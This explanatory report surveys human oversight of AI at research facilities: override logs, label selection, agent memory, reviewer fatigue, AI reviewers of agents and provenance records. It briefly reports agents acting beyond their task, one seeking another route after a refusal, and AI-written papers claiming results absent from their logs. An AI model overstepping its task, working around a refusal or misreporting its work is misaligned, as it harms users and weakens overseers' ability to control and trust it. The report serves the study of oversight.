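LHCb's shifters had labelled every run in that data set. Many AI systems will instead show people only the cases the software flags, so the resulting log will give a distorted picture of the software's errors. Suppose a model screens 1,000 histograms, 50 of which are bad.

| | Flagged by the model | Passed by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40 | 10 | 50 |
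| Good | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If shifters see only the 60 flagged histograms, they confirm 40 and override 20. The log then records the 20 false alarms but not the ten bad histograms the model missed, so every recorded correction pushes the model toward flagging less.

Retraining on this log can make the model worse while its record appears to improve. For example, if the new version flags ten fewer good histograms and five fewer bad ones, the next log will have 35 correct flags out of 45, or 78%, compared with 67% before. The number of missed faults will have risen from ten to 15, but this increase can't be seen in the log.

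Shifters can supply the missing evidence by auditing a random sample of the unflagged histograms. If they check 10% of the 940, they look at 94 more histograms and find, on average, one of the ten misses. Each audited histogram represents ten unflagged ones, so one miss in the audit gives an estimate of ten overall. Developers should therefore give each audited histogram ten times the weight of a flagged one when they estimate error rates or retrain the model.

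A single audit, however, has about a 35% chance of finding none of the ten misses, so a clean result on one day is weak evidence that the model is working. After ten batches of this size, the audits would usually find seven to 13 of the 100 misses. That is accurate enough to show whether the miss rate is nearer 20% or 50%, but not to detect a small change.

Software can also guarantee that nothing goes unchecked for too long. Anzalone describes a program by Bower (2020) that monitors a detector at ALICE. The detector switches off a channel when its current gets too high. The program chooses which channels to watch, but it must check any channel it has skipped for a set number of rounds. It found unusual currents hours before a channel switched off, which gave operators time to act.

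An override can also alter the data that developers later use for training. LHCb shifters usually stop a run when they see a fault, so bad runs are shorter, and their histograms have fewer counts and look rougher. A model may then learn that rough histograms are bad, which is useless for catching a fault at the start of a run. Steen reports that scaling the histograms removes only part of this effect. Developers could test for the effect by cutting good runs to the same length and checking whether the model flags them.

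Corrections also vary with the skill of the person making them. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared two people who corrected a robot as it learned a pushing task. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete the task and the unskilled one 125. A method that learned mainly by copying the corrections reached an average success rate of 63% after an hour, but its lower confidence bound was as low as 40%. A reinforcement learning method depended less on who made the corrections. Two operators are too few to show how large the effect would be at a facility, but the result is a reason to record who made each correction.

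A useful log should distinguish between output that a person checked and accepted, output that a person checked and changed, and output that nobody checked. Many systems record the first and third in the same way, as no override. The log should also contain the system's original proposal, the conditions at the time and the operator's reason.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random audits are fair but inefficient, since most of the cases they select are easy. In active learning, software instead selects the cases whose labels are likely to improve the model most. The prototype's checker is one example. A common, simpler method is to select the cases where the model is least certain.

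Entropy measures that uncertainty. For two possible labels with probabilities q and 1 − q, it is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This gives 1 bit when the labels are equally likely, 0.29 bits at 95% to 5%, and 0.08 bits at 99% to 1%. If the probabilities are sound, a shifter's answer resolves more than three times as much uncertainty at 95% to 5% as at 99% to 1%.

Suppose 200 of the 940 unflagged histograms have scores close to the threshold and include eight of the ten misses. Checking 80 of these and 15 of the other 740 takes about as much work as the random audit but finds about three misses instead of one. If the software selects histograms at random within each group, developers can still estimate the total number of misses without bias by weighting the results to account for the fraction of each group checked.

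Some checks have to remain random across all cases, because a model may classify a new kind of fault as normal with such high confidence that the shifter is never asked about it. Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to which labels are useful. If a histogram is so ambiguous that experts would split evenly, the model may be very uncertain, but another label would do little to improve it. Anzalone therefore suggests methods that estimate how much an answer would improve the model. Such a method could also account for the shifter's workload, for example by holding back a question if the shifter has already answered five in the past hour.

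### Gravity Spy

The gravitational-wave observatories have combined human labels with a classifier on a large scale since 2016. Gravity Spy, as Zevin and colleagues described it in 2017, turns glitches into images that show how their frequency changes over time. Volunteers on a public website sort the images by appearance, and so does a neural network trained on images that people have labelled.

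Volunteers begin with a few distinctive types of glitch and move on to harder ones as they show they can recognize the easier ones. The project combines the network's score with the volunteers' answers, taking into account each volunteer's accuracy on images with known labels. By the end of the third observing run, the network had classified 233,981 glitches from Hanford and 379,805 from Livingston, according to a 2023 paper by Jane Glanzer and colleagues. Experts could not have labelled that many images by hand in a reasonable time.

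The volunteers' most valuable contribution may be noticing patterns that fit none of the existing types. In 2021, Soni and colleagues described two new types of glitch from the third run, which they studied with the help of volunteers and detector specialists. They added both to the training data and reclassified the glitches. One new type, which they linked to ground motion, was the most common at Livingston, with 27% of the glitches there, and the other made up 8%. The earlier network had been assigning about a third of Livingston's glitches to types that did not fit them, and collecting more labels of the old types would not have exposed the problem.

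A facility can copy this by giving reviewers an option such as "none of these" and having an expert regularly look through those cases. The labels only describe what a glitch looks like, so finding its cause still takes work on the detector.

### Corrections that an agent keeps as notes

A team that runs a language-model agent can store an operator's correction as text, and usually does not retrain the model after each one. When a similar task comes up, software searches the stored notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions. Du and colleagues cite a system by Vriza and colleagues that works this way at the hard X-ray nanoprobe and at a robotic synthesis station. Scientists can teach its agents during operation.

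Storing corrections as searchable notes has practical advantages over retraining the model. A correction can take effect on the next task, and staff can read, edit or delete it. But it works only if the search finds the note and the model follows it. The search may also return a note about one sample when the task involves a different sample with a similar name.

The system can stop using a correction even within one session. At the Bionanoprobe, the program that searches for regions to scan gives its model the current settings and the last ten recorded events, each cut to a few hundred characters. A correction that changes a setting therefore stays in effect, but the model no longer receives a remark recorded only as an event after ten more events, although the remark stays in the log.

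Some research agents update their memory with little review. Emami and colleagues list one system that writes a user's corrections into its agents' lasting memory during a run, and another that learns a user's preferences across sessions. At a shared instrument, one user's mistaken correction could affect every later group, whereas on a personal computer it would mostly harm that user.

### How a correction becomes a shared lesson

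The Advanced Photon Source (APS) team therefore treats an agent's memory of a session as separate from the facility's shared knowledge. Du and colleagues recommend that a lesson become authoritative only after evaluation, expert review, versioning and approval, and that staff be able to reverse it. Suppose the user in the earlier example, who rejected a drafted scan to protect a sample, was working with a polymer film.

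1. **Capture.** The software records the draft, the rejection, the user's reason, the sample and the beamline.
2. **Propose.** The agent drafts a lesson, such as a maximum exposure for films of this polymer.
3. **Evaluate.** Staff look for evidence, perhaps by making test exposures on a spare film.
4. **Review.** A beamline scientist decides whether the limit is right and whether it applies to one polymer or to many.
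5. **Publish a version.** The shared registry stores the lesson with its source, its evidence and the conditions in which it applies.
6. **Monitor.** If later users find the limit wrong, staff restore the previous version.

If the limit protects something irreplaceable, staff should also put it into the control software, because a model can misapply a written lesson.

Du and colleagues add several rules for keeping such a registry reliable. It should include failed and inconclusive attempts, or later agents may repeat them. If several agents repeat a claim that came from a single logbook entry, their agreement does not count as independent support. When someone corrects that entry, staff need to find the lessons that relied on it and review them again.

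Two updates can also conflict. Suppose an agent starts revising version 3 of a procedure, and an operator publishes version 4 before the agent finishes. The registry should reject the agent's update or evaluate it again, because it was based on an old version. Otherwise, the agent's update would silently erase the operator's changes.

The rules are sensible but largely untested. The team has turned at least one procedure, the survey of beam position monitors described earlier, into a shared skill after an expert checked it. It does not report how many proposed lessons experts have rejected, how long review takes or how often staff have had to reverse a change. Review could easily become a bottleneck at a busy beamline, so it would be reasonable to let a new note apply immediately to its author's session and require review only before others use it.

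### Drift and disagreement

A model that learns continuously has to adapt to harmless changes in the instrument without learning to treat faults as normal, but the software often cannot tell the two apart. In DINAMO, a person looks at each flagged run and decides whether the detector is faulty or conditions have changed in a way the software has not yet learned.

The faster the system adapts, the more harm a wrong answer does. In Steen's tests of the statistical method on LHCb data, the best setting gave each new good run a weight of about 47%, for runs of similar size. At that weight, one faulty run labelled "good" would move the reference almost halfway towards the fault. At a weight of 10%, about six such runs would be needed to move it that far, but the system would also follow real changes more slowly.

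Training a neural network on new data can also erase what it learned from old data. Steen's method for training a transformer kept every earlier anomalous run and mixed old and new examples so that good and bad runs appeared equally often. Recent runs were more likely to be selected. The method assumes that a pattern once labelled bad never becomes acceptable. If experts later decide that a noisy channel is harmless, someone has to relabel the old examples too, or the model will keep learning the old rule.

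Collecting enough new labels after a change can also take about a full shift, since 100 labels at one histogram every five minutes take more than eight hours. Jullian Parra and colleagues tried to shorten this by adding 499 artificial histograms for each real one. In simulation, the predictor then adapted faster to new conditions and handled new kinds of fault better. Their first attempt failed when conditions changed abruptly, apparently because the predictor had become too specialized in the artificial data. They had to increase the randomness in its training.

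Experts can disagree even when nothing has changed. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. Voting does not help if they were all trained with the same mistaken example. Staff should therefore keep each person's label and reason, not just the final verdict. The reasons often show whether people disagree about the facts or about the standard. For instance, two experts may see the same dead channels but have different physics analyses in mind, in which case the software needs two separate labels.

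When experts disagree about the facts, a senior expert can use extra evidence to settle a sample of the disputed cases. The rest are better left out of training or marked as uncertain, because forcing an answer would train the model to be more confident than the experts are.

### Testing an update before use

Developers should test a new version on cases it has not learned from, in the order they occurred. A random split of the data would let a model train on runs from just after the one it has to judge. Steen's method of testing each model on the next run avoids this.

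Even then, a high score can be misleading because faults tend to last for several runs. In Steen's synthetic data, the chance of a bad run was 80% after another bad run and 2.5% after a good one. A program that repeated the previous label would be right about 96% of the time but would never catch the start of a fault. Steen therefore also scored the models only on runs whose label differed from the one before. On these runs in the LHCb data, the transformer's balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. The statistical method scored 69%, a difference well within the variation from one training run to another. Steen describes the transformer as ready for CERN's monitoring system, but these results support a trial alongside the existing checks, not yet a replacement for them.

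Anzalone recommends such a trial, known as shadow mode. The new version processes live data, but its answers affect nothing. Staff can then compare it with the current version on three groups of cases:

- **Cases where the two versions disagree**, which show what the update would change.
- **A random sample of cases that both versions pass**, because both may miss the same faults.
- **Past cases that led to important corrections**, to see whether the update has undone an earlier lesson.

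A small difference between versions may be due to chance. If the new version catches five faults that the old one missed and misses none that the old one caught, a split that uneven would still occur about one time in 16 with two equally good versions. Faults are rare enough at many instruments that a convincing trial may take months, so developers may want to test on copies of real data with known faults added.

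An agent's lesson needs a similar test. Staff can replay the request that prompted the correction, then try similar requests, including some where the lesson should apply and some where it should not. They can do this on a simulator, or let the agent draft commands without sending them. If a lesson about one polymer also makes the agent shorten exposures for metal samples, the lesson's conditions are too broad.

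Before releasing a new model, staff should decide which results would make them restore the old one, such as a certain number of misses in the random audits. Restoring the old model does not remove the labels that shifters gave while they could see the new model's answers, and some of those labels may repeat its mistakes. If the log records which model each shifter saw, developers can find those labels and exclude them from the next round of training.

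## How reviewers go wrong and what helps

Approvals, data certificates and training labels are only as reliable as the people who give them. Reviewers miss more errors when the AI's output looks finished, when errors are rare, and when they have already answered dozens of similar prompts. Much of the evidence comes from software and medicine, so a facility has to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors before it can rely on them.

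### Hits and false alarms

A facility can assess a reviewer like any other detector, by hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate (d in the cost rule) is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate (f) is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects every proposal, for example, has a perfect hit rate.

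Suppose that a reviewer starts with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that the hit rate then drops to 50%. The reviewer may simply have become more willing to approve, in which case false alarms fall too. Or the reviewer may have become worse at telling wrong proposals from sound ones. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with a measure called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

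Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewer's sensitivity starts at about 2.2. If the false alarm rate falls to 1.5%, sensitivity is still 2.2, and only the reviewer's standard has changed. If the rate stays at 5%, sensitivity has dropped to 1.6, and the reviewer probably needs better information, more training or a rest.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured misses and false alarms among people with no software background who supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so their false alarm rate was about 6%. Some of the misses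 may be actions that participants wanted, since 88% of this group approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

### Accepting work that looks finished

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable monitoring aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Complacency is a related problem, in which people watch a system less closely because it has usually worked.

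AI agents produce the same kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The programmers resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

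Programming skill made a difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

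An accelerator script can pass every automatic limit and look finished, yet measure the wrong device. The operator has to notice the mistake, and knowing the machine well probably helps more with this than knowing the agent.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

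In 1,000 images, those rates mean 35 misses among 500 targets (7%), or three among ten (30%). So with a more reliable AI system, fewer errors can escape overall, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. But a facility that tests its reviewers on a training set where half the examples are faulty will probably overestimate the share of faults they catch on shift.

Reviewers may miss rare targets because they fall into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the problem as a shift in the standard people apply. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images and concluded that wandering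 attention was the main cause of misses when targets were rare. A reminder to be stricter might correct a shifted standard, but it would do little to help someone whose mind has wandered.

Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are the worst reported figures, not typical ones.

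### Two hours of prompts in a shift

An agent that asks for approval every two minutes produces 240 prompts in an eight-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes the operator two hours, on top of other duties such as answering alarms and helping users.

If 2% of the proposals are wrong, about five of the 240 need stopping. A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 5% of sound ones would stop about three of those five, along with 12 sound proposals. Four out of five rejections would then be mistakes, and an operator could easily conclude that objecting is a waste of time.

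The largest test of this kind of fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the supporting study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and at one point the software replaced an ordinary prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

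The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator protecting a beam. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

Some prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt may name a routine-looking script without showing its contents.

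### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate that high could come from careless users or from a very good agent. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Proposals approved | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every error and nothing else | 980 (98%) | 20 of 20 |
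| Has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% | 937 (94%) | 14 of 20 |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 970 (97%) | Usually none or one |

The careless reviewer's approval rate lies between those of the other two. Gaube and colleagues define appropriate reliance as intervening when the AI is wrong and trusting it when it works well. Recognizing appropriate reliance requires knowing which proposals were wrong.

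The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans may contain more to disagree with, or people may read them more carefully.

Approval habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarizes an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This would be sensible if users interrupt at the right moments, but the figures don't show whether they do.

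*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A facility that relaxes an approval rule because operators always say yes may therefore be mistaking the operators' fatigue for evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Besides the loss of skill mentioned earlier, Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens the attention and critical thinking that a supervisor needs. They also warn that developers may treat approvals as evidence of success. A system trained on a tired reviewer's approvals could learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review worse.

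Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into automation, programmers' accounts of supervising agents, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from approving magnet settings. The evidence supports the argument well for short-term problems such as fatigue and over-trust, but it is much less certain whether years of supervising agents do lasting damage to trained operators.

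They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They say that agents act instead of just returning results, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the objection some support. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain, but reviewers can evidently improve within a session.

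### How much of this applies to a control room

When gravitational-wave experts re-examined 27 candidates whose original notices mentioned no data problem, they found a problem in four of them. At the National Synchrotron Light Source II, the scientist directing the agents caught between 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' corrected errors. Neither result measures the share of errors that a human reviewer would catch, because the gravitational-wave experts may have applied a different standard from the original reviewers, and the agents fixed many errors before the scientist could.

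*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. An approval prompt is more like the screening image than like Mackworth's clock, one of those classic experiments, because it stays in view until the operator responds. An operator who approves a bad command has therefore usually had time to examine it.

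Other differences could make operators better or worse at catching errors than the people in these studies. Operators know their machine, have a lot to lose and can ask a colleague. But a wrong magnet current may look exactly like a right one, whereas a baggage screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like. Hit rates probably also fall at a facility when errors are rare and the checking is repetitive, but the sizes of these effects were measured in other kinds of work and are not suitable for direct use in a cost calculation.

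### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Anthropic found that testers who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, which supports asking less often. Yan's results suggest this may not be enough. In a second group, a model handled eight safe actions by itself and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who saw every action.

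A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts on average, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, though the study did not test this. An 18-action session is also too short to show much relief from fatigue.

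Software could allow tested, reversible actions within operating limits and send only the rest to reviewers. If this reduced 240 prompts to 40, review would take 20 minutes instead of two hours. If all five errors were among the 40, the share of reviewed proposals that were wrong would rise from 2% to about 12%, which should help reviewers stay alert. Staff would still need to audit a random sample of the actions the software allowed.

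The remaining prompts should make the consequences of an action obvious. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether people can recover from the action and requiring extra confirmation when recovery is difficult. It also reports that an agent may look for another way to proceed after a refusal. An operator who rejects a motor movement because the sample is fragile should therefore be able to rule out every movement that carries the same risk, or the agent may try a slightly different command.

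A better display alone may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, a tendency called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first, which also leaves a record for later audits. They cite earlier research to support this but do not test it. They also acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

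The method suits data certification. A shifter can label a histogram before the software shows its own label, so developers get a label that cannot have been copied from the model. The method is harder to use at an approval gate, where there may be nothing to judge until the agent makes a proposal. An operator could still write down the scan range they expect before opening the script.

This step would also add four hours to the shift if it took one extra minute on each of 240 prompts, so a facility should keep it for a few important decisions.

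### Planted errors

Staff can insert known errors into the review queue to keep reviewers alert, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

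Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference in how often participants resolved hidden defects before and after a visible failure, so the finding needs replicating. If it holds, planting one error a week would barely improve a reviewer's attention, though it could still help measure the share of errors the reviewer catches.

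### A second reviewer, and rotation

A second reviewer helps less when neither reviewer can see some of the errors. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. But if 20% of the errors don't show on the screen, each person has to catch 87.5% of the visible ones to reach 70% overall, and the pair catches only about 79%. If either person can reject a proposal, the false alarm rate also rises, from 5% for one reviewer to nearly 10% for the pair.

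Having people work in pairs was another of the seven remedies that failed in the visual search experiments. Each person may have relied on the other, or both may have lost attention in the same way. A second reviewer at a facility should therefore decide before hearing the first reviewer's verdict, and preferably look at different evidence. For a change to an accelerator, one reviewer could read the script while the other checks the proposed settings against the live machine.

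To counter reviewer fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks and moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They again cite earlier work and report no trial with people who supervise agents. The lower catch rates after many prompts are a reason to try rotation and breaks, but they don't show that a break restores performance. Frequent handovers can also lose information about the state of the machine, and a lone operator on a night shift has nobody to swap with. Delaying non-urgent proposals until morning may be more practical.

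### Using AI to review AI

In Anthropic's study, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version was less successful with real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 unauthorized or otherwise overeager actions from actual use, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about one in a shift of 240 actions.

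Human testers added little as a backup to this AI reviewer. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%). Letting either one block a command would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did better on the commands the AI blocked, catching 15%, so people and the AI seem to have found some of the same commands difficult.

A reviewing model that resembles the agent may share more of its errors, because both can misread the same instruction. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations. In tests, the reviewer performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results.

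A facility needs a more independent check than this. If the agent and its AI reviewer both look up a magnet in the same faulty database, they will both choose the wrong one. A simulator, a hardware reading or a fixed limit can reveal an error without relying on a language model.

The AI reviewer also looked mostly for dangers visible in the command itself or in the user's request, such as deleting files or publishing private data, but whether an accelerator command is dangerous may depend on the state of the beam. Anthropic says its AI reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That advice is consistent with the human testers' poor result, since people who click through a long series of prompts are not reviewing carefully. An accelerator could use AI to screen routine proposals and save the operator's attention for the few that can interrupt the beam.

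### Measuring a facility's own reviewers

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Staff can insert past mistakes, such as a similar but wrong device name or a value off by a factor of ten, into ordinary-looking prompts. The software must send nothing to the hardware, whatever the reviewer answers, and must reveal the test immediately afterwards. Otherwise an operator might believe a magnet has moved when it has not.

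If reviewers were tested once per shift for 50 shifts and caught 35 of the errors, their hit rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. After 200 tests at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. More frequent tests would narrow it sooner, but they would also make errors more common and probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

Planted errors cover only the mistakes staff have thought of, so a facility should also audit real decisions. Suppose reviewers correctly rejected 30 proposals in a month, and an expert who checks a random 10% of the approved ones finds two that were wrong. That suggests about 20 errors got through, so reviewers caught about 30 of 50, a hit rate of about 60%. With only two errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 93%, so the audit has to continue for several months. Checking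 the rejected proposals as well gives the false alarm rate. The expert should judge each proposal before seeing the reviewer's decision.

Review times can give an earlier warning. If operators approve complicated scripts as quickly as simple ones, they may have stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance. Staff should know that tests take place. Because each person gets so few tests, the facility should report results for the whole crew.

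The crew should then compare hit rates by type of error, time of day and number of prompts already answered. If most misses come late in a long series, operators need fewer prompts or more breaks. If they miss the same type of error at any hour, the screen probably does not show what they need to recognize it.

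## Records, explanations and trust

A facility can audit its reviewers only if it has kept a record of what they saw and decided. Scientists who want to check a published result need much the same record, and so does anyone trying to find out who was responsible for a mistake.

### What a record has to contain

Raw data and instrument settings show what an experiment measured. If an AI agent chose the measurements, the data don't show why it chose them or who could have stopped it. Provenance is the record of which inputs, software, settings and decisions produced a result. For an AI-assisted result, it should include:

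- the request, with its time and the identity of the person who made it
- the plan and any later versions of it
- the model and its version, with its instructions and settings
- each tool call, with its arguments and result
- each approval, refusal or override, with the person's name and reason

Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which Kim and colleagues examined papers that AI agents wrote about open research problems. Most of the papers reported results that could not be traced to the agents' own logs, which someone reading only the papers could hardly have noticed.

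Even identifying the model can be hard. In PegasusAI Studio, the workflow system described earlier, every agent on the public service requests the same model name. Thareja and colleagues explain that a gateway then passes the request to one of several open-weight models, or to a commercial model if those fail. If a log recorded only the requested name, a reader could not tell which model answered.

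*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that facilities should record the decisions of any learned model that affects an experiment, not just language models. For a learned accelerator controller, the record would include the saved version of the model, how software prepared its input, and the rule that turned its output into an action.

The reason for a decision is the easiest part of a record to lose. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) reports a seven-month audit of a notebook that people and AI agents shared. The reason for accepting one curve fit over several others survived only in the free text of one agent's study. A dedicated field would have made it much easier to find.

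Asking people to explain every action would be tedious and often pointless. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) describes an instrument session in which 671 recorded events formed 215 cycles of observing, acting and observing again, all under one unchanged policy. It recommends that software record the details of each automated choice, including rejected options, while people explain only consequential choices, such as selecting a region or stopping the experiment.

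### The record of one scan

On 19 May 2026, a scientist at the COSMIC-Scattering beamline of the Advanced Light Source asked an AI agent to run the two-axis scan mentioned earlier as an example of approving a range. The table is a record of the scan compiled from the account in *Lightfall*.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Scan the current from a detector diode, moving the detector's rotation and translation from 0 to 5 each, with default settings otherwise |
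| Person | The scientist's login identity |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| First tool call | Find the running copy of Tsuchinoko, the program that chooses measurement points |
| Second tool call | Send Tsuchinoko the detector, the axes and their limits |
| Third tool call | Start the scan with ten initial points, then measure where the statistical model is most uncertain |
| Result | An identifier that leads to the data in the facility's catalogue |
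| Approval or override | None described |
| Reason for the range | None described |

Lightfall writes the tool calls and the data identifier to the beamline's logbook as one entry. It also stores the scan's parameters with the data, which matters here because the scientist asked for defaults, and those may change in a later version of the software. Another scientist could repeat the scan from this record but could not tell why the range ended at 5. The request also gave no units, so a reader would have to look them up in the device settings.

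A record of settings also has to include evidence that they took effect. In the National Synchrotron Light Source II session described earlier, the log accurately recorded that the lead agent had confirmed the minimum step, but the setting had not taken effect.

### How provenance standards represent it

If every facility invented its own format, software could not follow a result from a beamline to a computing centre. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model called PROV in 2013. It has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data or another object, an activity is something that happens, and an agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for it. Named relations connect them:

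| PROV relation | In the COSMIC scan |
|---|---|
| used | The scan used the limits of 0 and 5 |
| wasGeneratedBy | The scan produced the data set |
| wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent started the scan |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent worked for the scientist |

PROV has no specific class for a prompt or a call to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for AI agents, their tools, the models they call, and the prompts and responses. A scientist could then trace the data set back through the scan and the tool call to the model's response and the prompt behind it.

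They designed it partly for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A physics model scores the possible control settings for each layer, and an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. A person who finds a bad layer can search the record backwards for the cause and forwards for other affected layers.

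The preliminary evaluation used a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues showed that the record could answer such questions, but not that it helped anyone find a fault sooner. Their first version stored only an agent's name and identifier, although the format allows for software versions.

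The same graph also needs to include approvals. An earlier extension, PROV-DfA, represents the actions of people who steer a workflow. A facility could combine the two and record the operator's approval as an activity with a time, person and reason, linked to the exact script the operator saw.

### Gaps and changes in the record

Agents often run scripts, and the log may show only the command that started each one. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant, run on a scientist's own computer, that addresses this by comparing the working folder before and after each command. The software reports the limits of this method. It does not calculate a fingerprint for files larger than 512 MB, and it shortens tool arguments longer than 4 KB. Detector files can easily exceed 512 MB. Comparing files would also miss any motor movements the script caused, so a beamline needs the control system's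 log as well.

The assistant's notebook is hash-chained, so each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, and altering an old entry breaks the chain. This makes later changes detectable but doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. Such protection still seems rare. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found few reports of tamper-evident records, though they chose the works by following citations and may have missed some.

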